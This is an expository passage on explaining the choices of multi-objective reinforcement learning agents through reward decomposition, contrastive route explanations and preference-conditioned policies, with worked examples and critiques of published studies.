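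A third method, drSARSA, bases its forecasts on the next action the agent took during training, including random exploratory ones. Its bars therefore describe an agent that still explores, so a drone's collision bar could show a larger expected loss than the finished drone would face. This made little difference in Cliffworld, where the grid is small enough to calculate the true values. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA both came very close to those values, while HRA's forecasts stayed far off.

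### The shortest sufficient reason

To answer "why the detour and not the gap?", one subtracts the gap's bars from the detour's. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation and write it as

$$\Delta_c=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

where a₁ is the chosen action and a₂ the alternative. As a chart, the drone's differences look like this:

| In favour of the gap | Objective | In favour of the detour |
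|---:|:---:|:---|
| ███ 3 | Progress | |
| | Collision | █████ 5 |
| █ 1 | Energy | |
| | Signal | █ 1 |

Four bars are easy to read, but the reward for OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten terms. For such cases Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of a set of gains, MSX⁺, and a set of losses, MSX⁻. First, add up everything that the chosen action loses:

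$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

MSX⁺ is the smallest set of gains whose sum exceeds d. You can find it by sorting the gains from largest to smallest and adding them one by one until the sum exceeds d. This works because, for any number of gains, the largest ones give the highest sum. If the two largest gains don't exceed d, for example, no other pair will.

MSX⁻ then shows why none of the gains in MSX⁺ is superfluous. Let v be the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

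$$v=\sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c$$

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of losses whose magnitudes add up to more than v. If several sets with the same number of losses qualify, MSX⁻ is the one with the largest total. The same rule settles ties in MSX⁺.

The drone loses 3 on progress and 1 on energy, so d = 4. The largest gain is 5, for collisions. Since 5 is more than 4, MSX⁺ contains collisions alone and signal drops out. Removing the only member of MSX⁺ leaves v = 0. Either loss exceeds 0 on its own, and progress is the larger, so MSX⁻ contains progress alone. In a sentence:

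> The drone took the detour because it expected a collision penalty 5 points lower there than in the gap. This outweighed the detour's expected losses, mainly 3 points of progress.

A small change in the forecasts can make the explanation much longer. If the collision gain were 3.5, the drone would still take the detour, by half a point. But 3.5 is less than 4, so MSX⁺ would need signal as well. Then v would be 3.5, which the progress loss of 3 doesn't exceed, so MSX⁻ would need energy too, and the "minimal" explanation would list all four objectives. (At the other extreme, an action may win on every objective. The paper gives both sets as empty in that case, although its formula would still put the largest gain in MSX⁺.)

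The selection depends only on the size of the differences, but Miller's review found that people also choose causes by what they find surprising or relevant. An operator who has just lost radio contact with another drone may care most about the signal bar, and would need the full chart.

Researchers still use both formats. Six of the works in Saulières' 2025 survey combine reward decomposition with another explanation method, and the survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents difference charts and minimal sufficient explanations as tools for wireless systems.

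### Finding faults in the reward

Juozapaitis and colleagues had mainly experts in mind, although *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested similar bars on non-experts. One of the Juozapaitis team's examples for experts was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft earns 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also loses points for using fuel and receives shaping rewards, small hints that speed up learning, for instance for slowing down or approaching the pad. The trained agent landed reliably. Near the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, its minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance to the pad. The shaping rewards had largely replaced the goal in the agent's decisions, and an engineer who saw only good landings could easily have missed this.

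MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues later saw the same tendency in their own lunar lander (*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues decomposed the reward of agents that adjust video streams for virtual-reality headsets (*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, 2024). They found that, of the reward's three terms, the share of data packets that arrive contributed most to good performance.

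### CrystalBox, a predictor for a finished controller

An engineer who has only the finished agent cannot go back and split its training reward by objective. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024; first released in 2023) instead trains a separate network to predict the return on each objective and leaves the agent unchanged.

They tested it on two controllers for computer networks. Maguro picks from a short list of picture qualities for the next few seconds of an online video, and its reward combines quality, changes in quality and stalling. Aurora can pick any rate for a computer to send data, and its reward combines throughput, delay and lost data.

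Patel and colleagues begin with two moments in a video stream that have almost the same recent history. Maguro chose medium quality at the first moment and high quality at the second. The researchers first tried LIME, a common feature-attribution method. For both moments and both qualities, it ranked the same inputs as most important: recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video and the amount already downloaded. CrystalBox forecast that high quality would make the video stall at the first moment but not at the second.

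Such forecasts depend on how the viewer's connection will behave, which nobody can simulate well, so engineers train these controllers on logs of network conditions. CrystalBox uses the same logs. It runs the trained controller on them, records the discounted reward that follows for each objective, and trains its neural network to predict these amounts from the situation and the action. Some runs start with an action that the controller might not have chosen, because answering "why not high quality?" requires a forecast for high quality too. The neural network takes the controller's internal encoding of the situation as input, since the returns are easier to learn from this encoding than from the raw measurements.

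Patel and colleagues compared CrystalBox with two methods that run simulations whenever someone asks for an explanation. The simpler one simulates forward from the present situation using randomly chosen logs. The other sorts the logs into clusters and draws from the cluster closest to current conditions. On logs new to all three methods, CrystalBox had the lowest squared errors for all three objectives in both systems, both for the controllers' own actions and for alternatives. The team reports the errors as distributions and gives no single accuracy figure. On the full set of video logs, the ranking stayed the same but the gaps narrowed, probably because most of the connections are fast enough for the highest quality, which leaves little to predict. CrystalBox answered in under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250.

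At that speed, an operator can use the forecasts as alarms. CrystalBox caught most long stalls with few false alarms, while the simulations caught none. The simulations caught more of the large changes in quality but also raised more false alarms. The forecasts also helped in choosing the weights. With a stalling weight of 100, Maguro often lowered the quality on connections that looked good, and stalling was usually the objective with the largest difference. With weights of 25 and 10, it did so less often, and stalling was less often the reason.

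When Patel and colleagues trained the predictor and the controller together for Aurora, giving the predictor more weight made the controller worse without improving the predictor's forecasts. They suggest that the forecasts did not improve because the correct returns change whenever the policy does.

CrystalBox's fidelity score compares its forecasts with the returns that followed, so it measures how well CrystalBox predicts the consequences of an action. The controller may have chosen the action for other reasons. If a flaw in training had made Maguro choose medium quality at random, CrystalBox could still correctly forecast that the video would have stalled at high quality, which would justify the choice without explaining why Maguro made it.

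### A value map for each objective

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, applied the idea to robots that choose a place in an image. They explained these choices instead of individual movements because people rarely care about the exact path of a robot's arm, and because a movement such as "left" could serve several goals if several objects lie to the left.

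In one simulation, a flying robot looks down on a scene of blocks and picks a pixel to land on. It gets 1 point if the spot is flat (tilted by at most 5 degrees) and another if the spot is also coloured rather than grey. In the other, a robot arm with a suction cup picks up objects from a table. It gets 1 point for a cube-shaped object and none for a bowl, plus up to 1 point for colour, on a scale that rises from red to purple.

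For each objective, a separate network produces a map with a Q-value for every pixel. The robot adds the maps and acts at the pixel with the highest sum. As in drQ, training updates every map on the assumption that the robot's next action will be the one that is best overall. A person can lay the maps over the scene and see, for example, where the landing robot expects flat ground. A bright area always means that the robot expects a high return on that objective from acting there, whereas bright areas in the attribution heat maps for He and colleagues' quadrotor have no fixed meaning.

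For the explanation, the team compares the selected pixel with the best pixel on each separate map. One published example has these values:

| Pixel | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (a blue cube) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A, best for colour (a blue cube) | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B, best for shape (a red cube) | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The selected pixel's value is 0.540 higher than B's on colour and 0.229 lower on shape. A template turns these differences into a sentence saying that the robot chose the blue cube over the red one for its colour and not for its shape. The team also gave the figures to ChatGPT, which produced an explanation that the higher colour value made up for the lower shape value.

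The example shows how easily errors can arise between the agent and the text. The prompt for ChatGPT included both the values and the differences between them, and two of the differences were wrong. It listed the selected pixel's shape as 0.09 worse than A's, when it is 0.09 better. This made the selected pixel appear worse than A on both objectives, so the choice would have been impossible to explain. The published answer happened to concern B and to use the values rather than the differences.

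The values also look low. A successful grasp of a cube immediately earns 1 point for shape, and no later reward can be negative, so a cube's shape value should be close to 1 or higher unless the cup often misses. Even so, 90.93% of the robot's grasps over ten test runs were the best available, compared with 87.64% for an ordinary agent that had learned from the summed reward. An agent can rank its options correctly even when its forecasts are far too low, but a person who reads 0.516 as a prediction will be misled.

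### Rewards that do not come in named parts

Everything so far assumes that the reward is a sum of terms with meaningful names. A single score for winning or losing has no terms to separate, and the Q-values don't add up if the designer combines objectives in any way other than a weighted sum. MacGlashan and colleagues studied only weighted sums, but they point out that each term can itself be a complicated function of the situation, and that many standard test environments already build their rewards this way.

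When there are many terms, designers can group them. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* groups the terms for a simulated fighter pilot by meaning. Each group's bar equals the sum of its members' bars, so a gain and a loss in the same group can cancel out and be hidden.

Terms with separate names can still depend on each other. If a collision ends the delivery drone's flight, it also ends the drone's progress, so the progress bar's forecast of 10 for the gap is already reduced by the chance of hitting a wall. The sum is still correct, but someone who reads the collision bar as the full loss from a crash will underestimate that loss.

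If nobody has split the reward into separate terms, a program may be able to. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model splits the code of the reward function into objectives. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a network to find the parts from the total reward alone. For each part, the network learns a mask that keeps as little of the image as possible while still letting it predict the reward, and the masks for different parts should share as little information as possible. The masks also address another shortcoming of reward bars, which do not show which part of the scene a forecast depends on.

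The method was tested on two Atari games. In Gopher, a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling in a hole. When the agent saw only the masked parts of the image, it chose the same action as with the full image 84.58% of the time in Gopher and 65.75% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible for a while, so the rewards for pills and ghosts depend on each other, and the network had trouble predicting them separately. The parts also have no names, so the researchers had to inspect the masks to find out which one stood for the gopher, and an operator would have to trust that somebody had labelled them correctly.

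### Wrong forecasts

The bars are estimates, and their errors can cancel out. If the drone's progress forecast for the detour is 2 too high and its collision forecast is 2 too low, the total is still 4 and the drone still takes the detour, but the chart shows a smaller sacrifice of progress and a smaller gain in safety. For an agent that chooses by adding up these forecasts, the chart still explains the choice accurately because it shows the numbers the agent used, but it is a poor guide to what will happen.

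Separate bars make some errors easier to catch. A penalty can never be positive, but Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive forecasts for the speed penalty in an HRA lander. They traced the error to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. It had produced small positive values early on, and each round of learning magnified the values from the last. With only a single Q-value, the error would have made the action look promising.

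MacGlashan and colleagues forced the crash forecast of their own lander to stay at or below zero. This made the agent's bars easier to interpret but didn't make it fly better. They also compared each forecast with the rewards that followed. Only the landing forecast was clearly inaccurate, in the last moments after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's inputs do not change during the wait, so they did not show how close the reward was. Adding a timer to the inputs largely fixed the forecast.

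Small differences between estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested how well a network that forecasts success could rank an agent's possible next steps. When the gap between its forecasts for two steps was in the smaller half of all gaps, it ranked them correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When the gap was in the largest quarter, it was right 71% of the time. The network forecast a single total, whereas a reward difference chart subtracts such estimates separately for each objective, and the chart's shortest bars could easily have the wrong sign.

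### When a separate network picks the action

Many modern agents, especially for robots, consist of two networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that picks the action. The critic guides the actor during training, but the trained actor may not pick the action that the critic rates highest. *Adaptive actuation of magnetic soft robots using deep reinforcement learning* (2022) reports a point in a soft robot's movement where the actor raised the magnetic field along one axis by 0.3 millitesla, while the action the critic rated highest was to lower it by about 0.15. The two agreed in most of the other cases plotted in the paper.

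The critic's estimates and the agent's choices can disagree enough to affect results. In the 2026 experiments on ranking next steps, the agent proposed four actions at a time. Taking the most frequent proposal succeeded in 56.9% of attempts. When the researchers tried each proposal for one step in a copy of the environment and let the critic choose among the outcomes, success rose to 70.4%. The critic evidently had information that the agent did not use when choosing, so bars drawn from such a critic would show reasons the agent had ignored as if they explained its choices.

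MacGlashan and colleagues adapted reward decomposition to agents of this kind. Their critic has one output for each objective, and the actor learns to increase the weighted sum of these outputs. A simple version performed worse than the ordinary algorithm. After two corrections, one of which stops the objectives from changing the shared network in conflicting ways, it did slightly better than the ordinary algorithm on average across eight test environments. The algorithm also rewards the actor for some randomness, which keeps it exploring, so a complete chart needs an extra bar for that reward.

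They also argue that the height of a bar can be a poor guide to its effect. Suppose the drone expects 50 points for staying in radio contact, whichever way it flies. The bar is the tallest on the chart, but it has no bearing on the choice. For actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, they therefore measure an objective's influence by how much its value would change if the action changed slightly:

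$$I_c=\lambda\,\lVert w_c\nabla_a Q_c(s,a)\rVert$$

Here w_c is the priority weight, ∇ₐQ_c is the slope of the objective's value as the action varies, and λ is a constant. For a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course, forward progress had the most influence on nearly every step. Avoiding a fall had more influence when the robot was about to drop into a pit, and again when an obstacle had permanently stopped it and it stood still instead of falling over. However, the slopes of all the objectives cancel out at the exact best action, so with only two objectives, the measure would show equal influence even if the agent had sacrificed nearly all of one for the other.

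Influence still describes the critic, and MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that its link to the agent's choices is weaker when the actor learns from the rewards it collected instead of from Q-values. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), the critic has an output for each objective, so the separate forecasts need no extra computation. But when two objectives would push the policy in opposite directions, the algorithm removes the part of the lower-priority push that opposes the higher-priority one. The actor therefore doesn't learn to maximize a plain sum, and adding up the bars may not reproduce its choice.

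A partial safeguard is to check, before showing a chart, whether the agent's action has a higher forecast total than the alternative. If the delivery drone had flown through the gap with a forecast of 2 against 4 for the alternative, the forecasts would not explain its choice, and the operator should see the mismatch instead of an explanation. Passing the check doesn't prove that the forecasts drove the choice, since an actor can select the critic's highest-rated action for other reasons.

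## A robot that explains its route by the one it rejected

A reward difference chart compares two actions on the assumption that the agent returns to its own policy immediately afterwards, which can be misleading. Suppose somebody asks a delivery robot why it did not take the short corridor past the offices. If its policy avoids offices, the robot would turn round after one step into the corridor, so the chart would show a few wasted seconds and nothing about the faster route. A proper answer has to compare the robot's whole policy with one that follows the corridor to the end.

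*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that explains its route through a building by comparing it with one it rejected. The robot should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of people's way. Its map shows distances, where obstacles are sparse or dense, and which areas are public, semi-private or private. The robot can drive at full or half speed, but at full speed it may hit something wherever there are obstacles.

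This robot's planner calculates its policy from a complete Markov decision process, including the probability of every outcome, rather than learning by trial and error. It uses costs in place of rewards and chooses the policy with the lowest expected weighted cost. Much of what follows depends on having the complete model.

### Objectives in units people know

For each objective, the designer writes a function that gives the expected amount an action adds in a given state, such as 12 seconds or 0.1 collisions. The planner applies the priority weights only when combining the objectives into a single total, so the original amounts remain available. Because the method does not discount later events, adding up each objective's amounts over a trip gives the trip's expected time and number of collisions.

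Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds of measure and word each differently:

| Kind of measure | Example | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | "the expected number of collisions is 0.8" |
| Standard unit | Travel time | "the expected travel time is 10 minutes" |
| Graded scale | Intrusion | not intrusive at 5 locations, somewhat intrusive at 2 |

A count such as collisions has to be labeled "expected" because no single trip has 0.8 collisions. Travel time needs only a number and a unit. Intrusion is harder to report because the designer has to invent the scale. If a semi-private room scores 1 point and a private office scores 3, then a route through three semi-private rooms and a route through one office both score 3, and a reader can't tell from "an intrusion of 3" which kind of room the robot enters. The explanation therefore gives the expected number of locations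 at each level of intrusion.

Natural units also show something that the delivery drone's table did not, which is whether the collision score of −6 for the gap comes from a high risk of collision or a large weight on collisions. Suppose that one point of progress stands for one minute and each collision subtracts 100 points. Ignoring discounting, the expected number of collisions is 0.06 in the gap and 0.01 on the detour, and the gap is 3 minutes faster. The gap's collision score therefore reflects a fairly small risk multiplied by a large weight.

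*Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) uses the same kind of sentence for a simulated four-legged robot that has learned to walk, but fills it with raw rewards instead of such units. One explanation describes lowering the control reward from −5.025 to −8.236 in exchange for losing 45.045 units of survival reward and 0.417 of forward reward. A reader cannot tell whether −8.236 is an improvement or what 45.045 units of survival reward represent.

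### Finding a route to compare with

If the alternative were worse on every objective, the comparison would reveal no trade-off. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore use only Pareto-optimal alternatives, and they look for one per objective. Here is an invented set of routes, all through public corridors, for a robot whose weights make one collision as costly as 20 minutes:

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Weighted cost |
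|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A (chosen) | 10 | 0.2 | 14 |
| B | 9.5 | 0.25 | 14.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.6 | 17 |
| D | 4.5 | 1.2 | 28.5 |
| E | 6 | 0.9 | 24 |
| F | 13 | 0.1 | 15 |

The search begins with one objective, say travel time, and demands an improvement of a set size, say 4 minutes. Any alternative must then take at most 6 minutes. In general, the constraint for objective i is

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{a}x_{sa}\,q_i(s,a)\;\le\;J_i-\delta_i$$

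On the left, x_sa is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, and q_i(s, a) is the amount this action adds to objective i each time, so the sum is the alternative's expected total. On the right, J_i is the chosen policy's total and δ_i is the required improvement.

The planner then re-solves the original problem under this constraint, with the usual weights on the other objectives and a tiny weight on objective i. The tiny weight breaks ties, so if two routes met the time limit and had the same expected collisions, the planner would take the faster one. In the table, routes C, D and E meet the limit, and C has the fewest expected collisions. Compared with the route the planner chose, C saves 5 minutes but adds 0.4 expected collisions.

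Next, the search looks for a route with 0.1 fewer collisions and finds F, which takes 3 minutes longer than A. It finds no route less intrusive than A, because A already stays in public corridors. The robot then explains that its route is already the least intrusive one.

The alternative route returned depends on how large an improvement is demanded. Demanding a few seconds would return B, and a user would learn little about the robot's priorities from a trade of half a minute against 0.05 collisions. Demanding 5.2 minutes would exclude C by 12 seconds and return D, with twice as many collisions. To avoid such results, Sukkerd and colleagues suggest a soft constraint. The alternative must still improve on the chosen route, but it may fall short of the full demand, with a penalty that grows with the shortfall. They leave open how to choose the demand and the penalty, but suggest that a user's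 question could supply the demand.

They also require every alternative to be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The standard way of solving constrained problems can return policies that choose actions at random. With a limit of 7 minutes, for example, the robot could end up taking A 40% of the time and C 60%. Its trips would average exactly 7 minutes, although no single trip would take 7 minutes. Sukkerd and colleagues rule this out with extra yes-or-no variables, because the robot makes the trip only once and a fixed route is easier to describe.

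Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Conquer*, likewise note that people often prefer deterministic policies for reasons of safety, accountability or interpretability. Their method for learned agents solves a sequence of constrained problems and can find Pareto-optimal policies, like the mixed mining site, that weighted sums miss. Weighted sums also miss route B, because A or C scores better whatever the weight on collisions. A user may therefore see B in an explanation and prefer it, but be unable to get it by adjusting the weights.

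### The sentence and the drawing

The text starts with the robot's objectives and the expected consequences of its chosen route. A template with five gaps then presents each alternative. The gaps hold the improvements, the alternative itself, the deteriorations, and a short restatement of the gains and of the losses. For route C, the result is roughly this:

> I could shorten the expected travel time by 5 minutes by following [route C on the map] instead, but this would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the additional collisions.

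The amounts come from subtracting one policy's totals from the other's, and the wording comes from the designer's list of names for each objective. If an alternative gains or loses on several objectives, the template lists them all. In an example from *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), a set of slides about the project, the faster route saves only 1 minute but doubles the expected collisions from 0.2 to 0.4 and makes the robot very intrusive rather than somewhat intrusive.

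The second gap contains a drawing because a policy gives an instruction for every state, and writing them all out would take pages. The building map shows the alternative as a line, along with the obstacles and kinds of area that determine its costs. This works because the robot's states are mostly places. Sukkerd and colleagues do not offer a general method for drawing policies, and it is hard to see what the equivalent picture would be for a power grid.

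A drawing can also reveal differences that no objective measures. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a small game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. They placed the treasures so that policies with nearly the same value and time could head to opposite sides of the map. If one side were another country's waters, the captain would want to know, but the two scores would not show this. Similarly, a user looking at a drawing of the routes may recognise that route C passes a room where an exam is taking place.

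### An experiment with 99 participants

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could tell from the explanations whether the robot's plan suited a given set of priorities. They recruited 106 workers from the United States and Canada on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers to check questions. The other 99 were randomly divided into a control group of 49 and a group of 50 that received explanations.

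Each participant received a price list to use as their priorities, such as $1 for every second of travel, with further prices for collisions and intrusion. They then saw three delivery problems, each with a map and the robot's proposed route. In half of the problems across the study, the planner had used the participant's prices, so its route was the best available. In the other half, it had used different, randomly drawn priorities, and a better route existed. Participants judged whether each route was the best for their price list and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

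Both groups saw the route on the map and its expected time, collisions and intrusion. The explanation group also saw one to three rejected alternatives, with the comparisons described above. The study used 16 price lists and 48 problems, and the statistical model accounted for differences in participants' ability and problem difficulty.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Sukkerd and colleagues also write that people with explanations were 3.8 times "more likely" to be correct, which is a different claim and cannot be right, since the control group was already correct more than a quarter of the time. The published coefficients imply these chances for a typical participant on a typical problem:

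| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people facing a robot with the wrong priorities did slightly worse than chance. In his slides, Garlan attributes this to a tendency to agree with the robot. The participants also didn't notice that they were less accurate in these cases, as their confidence was practically the same whether or not the priorities matched.

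Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74), from about 2.8. The standardized effect size, which compares the difference with the spread of the answers, was 0.43, conventionally a medium effect. More confidence is welcome only if people are right, so the team also combined confidence with correctness in a single score. Each answer's confidence rating was added if the answer was correct and subtracted if it was wrong, giving scores from −4 to +4. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 points (1.03 to 2.42), with an effect size of 0.62. Scores were 1.10 points lower where the priorities differed.

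These are substantial improvements on a task with correct answers, which is better evidence than ratings alone. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) asked 100 people to rate explanations of single steps on a route, such as a move east "because it leads to the shortest route". None of the reasons mentioned anything the robot had given up. Adding such a reason raised people's ratings of their own understanding, while explaining only the most critical steps lowered them. The full version, which combined the two, did not raise the ratings, although the team had predicted it would.

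Still, it is unclear which part of Sukkerd and colleagues' explanation helped. Suppose a participant's price list makes a collision as costly as 10 minutes, not 20. Route A in the invented table then costs 12 and route C costs 11, so the robot's choice is not the best one. A participant given the explanation can work this out with a calculator, while a control participant would have to find route C on the map and estimate its collisions unaided. A bare table of the same alternatives might have worked just as well, but no group in the experiment received one.

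*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that people value the contrast itself. Participants generally preferred a complete description of a policy to a contrastive one when the complete description was no longer than the contrastive one. When the contrastive one was much shorter, the researchers found no significant difference. The price lists also made the robot experiment easier than real life, where few people know how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a collision.

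### What a learned policy would need

A trained agent often comes without a model of its environment, so its designers cannot simply solve the problem again under a new constraint. They need another way to obtain the alternative policy and to measure what both policies would do.

A simulator is the obvious tool for the measurements. With the drone's invented figures, 100 simulated flights would produce about one collision on the detour and six in the gap. Q-values are less suitable because discounting makes later collisions count for less, so the Q-value for the collision objective is not an expected number of collisions, even after dividing out the objective's weight.

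van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed learning a model of the environment if none exists, and simulating both policies in it. Their alternative comes from the user's question, for instance "why not go right until you reach the wall, and then up?" The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions in the question. The bonus fades with distance from the present state, so the alternative policy follows the user's suggestion for a while and then drifts back to the agent's own habits. Separate classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to a trap".

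In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants favoured explanations about policies over explanations about single actions. They chose between prepared examples from one small grid world, where the best next action was usually obvious. A user may also suggest a route that is not Pareto-optimal. If the route is bad, the simulation will show that, but the user will learn nothing about the agent's priorities.

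Finding a Pareto-optimal alternative usually requires more training. In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) continue training existing policies to maximize one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds, which resembles the robot's constrained search. They tested this method with up to nine objectives. In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) avoid collecting most of the new experience. They train a new policy to imitate the stored actions of agents that each specialize in one objective, giving more weight to actions that the specialists' critics rate highly under the desired trade-off. Other methods needed up to 1,000 times as many samples to get similar results from the same starting policies.

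This saving is possible only if someone has kept a specialist for every objective, along with its critic and stored experience. An engineer with one finished drone has none of these. Each new policy also has to run in the environment before anyone knows its returns. Training sets of policies for different priorities in advance removes the wait, but it still requires the computation.

The explanation is also weaker when the alternative is a trained policy. The planner's route C has the fewest expected collisions of any deterministic route that meets the time limit, so no such route could avoid the extra 0.4. If a trained policy is faster but has more collisions, it may just have learned to steer badly. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) proposes filtering out such differences in ability before comparing two agents' preferences, but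 the method requires both policies, their Q-values and the environment's transition probabilities.

The original agent's policy may also be suboptimal. An exact planner always chooses the route with the lowest weighted cost, but a trained drone may take the detour only because it never learned to fly through the gap. It would then be false to say that the time saved was "not worth" the risk, since the drone never had that option. As with reward charts, the safeguard is to score both policies with the agent's weights and withhold the explanation if the alternative scores better.

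### Is "not worth it" a reason?

The robot takes route A because A has the lowest weighted cost, so even for the planner, "not worth it" in the template's last sentence only repeats that the weights favour A. It doesn't explain why 5 minutes should not be worth 0.4 collisions. There may be little to explain if an engineer simply adjusted the weights until the robot drove acceptably.

The phrase "I decided" adds to the problem by presenting an engineer's setting as the robot's judgement. It also suggests that the robot considered route C and rejected it, but the search for C began only after the planner had selected A.

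The complaint is fair as far as the verdict goes, but the figures before it do add something. The robot passes up C, which would save 5 minutes for 0.4 more collisions, so its weights must make a collision at least as costly as 12.5 minutes. It also passes up F, which would avoid 0.1 collisions for 3 more minutes, so a collision can cost at most 30 minutes. A user who has never seen the weights now knows roughly what they are, in terms that a person can dispute. If most collisions are bumps against cardboard boxes, 12.5 minutes is far too much, and the user can ask for a different setting. (With three objectives in play, the limits are less clear-cut, because a route may be rejected for its intrusion as well as its collisions.)

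An explanation can also state only the conflict and leave the judgement to the user. Eifler's thesis on planning uses explanations of the form "to have this, you must give up that". These hold whatever the weights are, but they do not show why the robot chose one side of the trade-off, as the weights would.

When one objective is a rule, the robot can give a better reason for its choice. In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz describe a robot that goes to buy a watch with too little money. One of its objectives is to leave the shop with the watch. Another, with higher priority, is to leave with nothing it hasn't paid for. To explain why the robot came back without the watch, the system works out the alternative, walking out with the watch, and names the rule this would break. Few people would ask for further justification. But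 a strict ranking works badly for the delivery robot. If avoiding collisions always came before saving time, the robot would have to take F instead of A, and would accept an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bump. Kasenberg and colleagues' planner also uses weights, for objectives of equal rank.

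## How behaviour changes when the priorities change

The delivery robot compared its route with one rejected route at a time, using fixed weights. An operator who can adjust the weights will also want to know which setting would make an agent choose differently and how else its behaviour would change.

The delivery drone would fly through the gap if the factor k on its collision weight fell below 0.6, provided that it then flew on as cautiously as before.

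A drone retrained with cheaper collisions may also take risks further along, and that can move the switching point. Suppose that a courtyard behind the gap offers a faster but more dangerous way to the customer:

| Route | Total | k = 1 | k = 0.65 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Detour | 5 − k | 4 | 4.35 |
| Gap, then street | 8 − 6k | 2 | 4.1 |
| Gap, then courtyard | 11 − 10k | 1 | 4.5 |

The original drone would never enter the courtyard, so its forecast for the gap is based on taking the street afterwards. At k = 0.65, that forecast still favours the detour. A drone retrained at k = 0.65 would take the gap and then the courtyard, because the switch to the detour now happens at k = 2/3 instead of 0.6. If the new opportunity had been on the detour, the switching point would have moved below 0.6. Finding out how a drone with different priorities would fly therefore requires training one with those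 priorities.

### Agents that take the weights as an input

If a network takes the weights as an input, a user can change them without any retraining and watch what happens.

Sometimes little happens. Sun and colleagues' drone with sensor gates received its weights this way, although they affected only two small penalties. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, measured how well such agents respond. They ran an agent with 30 evenly spaced settings of the weights and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher return, and a negative one means that it tended to bring a lower return. They did this for three games, the last of them a team battle game:

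| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combos 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, death 0.96 |
| MOBA | death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

In Tetris the weights worked as intended. When the researchers switched them halfway through a game from combos and dropping to rotation alone, the agent soon rotated pieces much more often. In Snake, raising the weight on corpses tended to lower the return from corpses, so anyone who cited a high corpse weight to explain the agent's behaviour would have the effect backwards. The team suspects a fault in the reward design.

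The usual measures of quality can miss such failures. Hypervolume, for example, measures the size of the region of possible outcomes that a set of results matches or beats. In the battle game, an agent that could not receive weights scored 1.33, while the adjustable agent scored 0.37. One should therefore check that changing the priorities changes the behaviour before using them to explain a choice.

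### TREX: taking behaviours away one at a time

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic ask which parts of an agent's behaviour produce its trade-off between objectives under given priority weights. Their method, *TREX*, works on agents that are already trained. They tried it on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner rewarded for speed and for saving energy; Ant, a four-legged robot rewarded for distance along two axes; and Swimmer, a chain of joints with much the same objectives as HalfCheetah. Each agent was a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded behaviour to predict the next action, and took the priority weights as an input.

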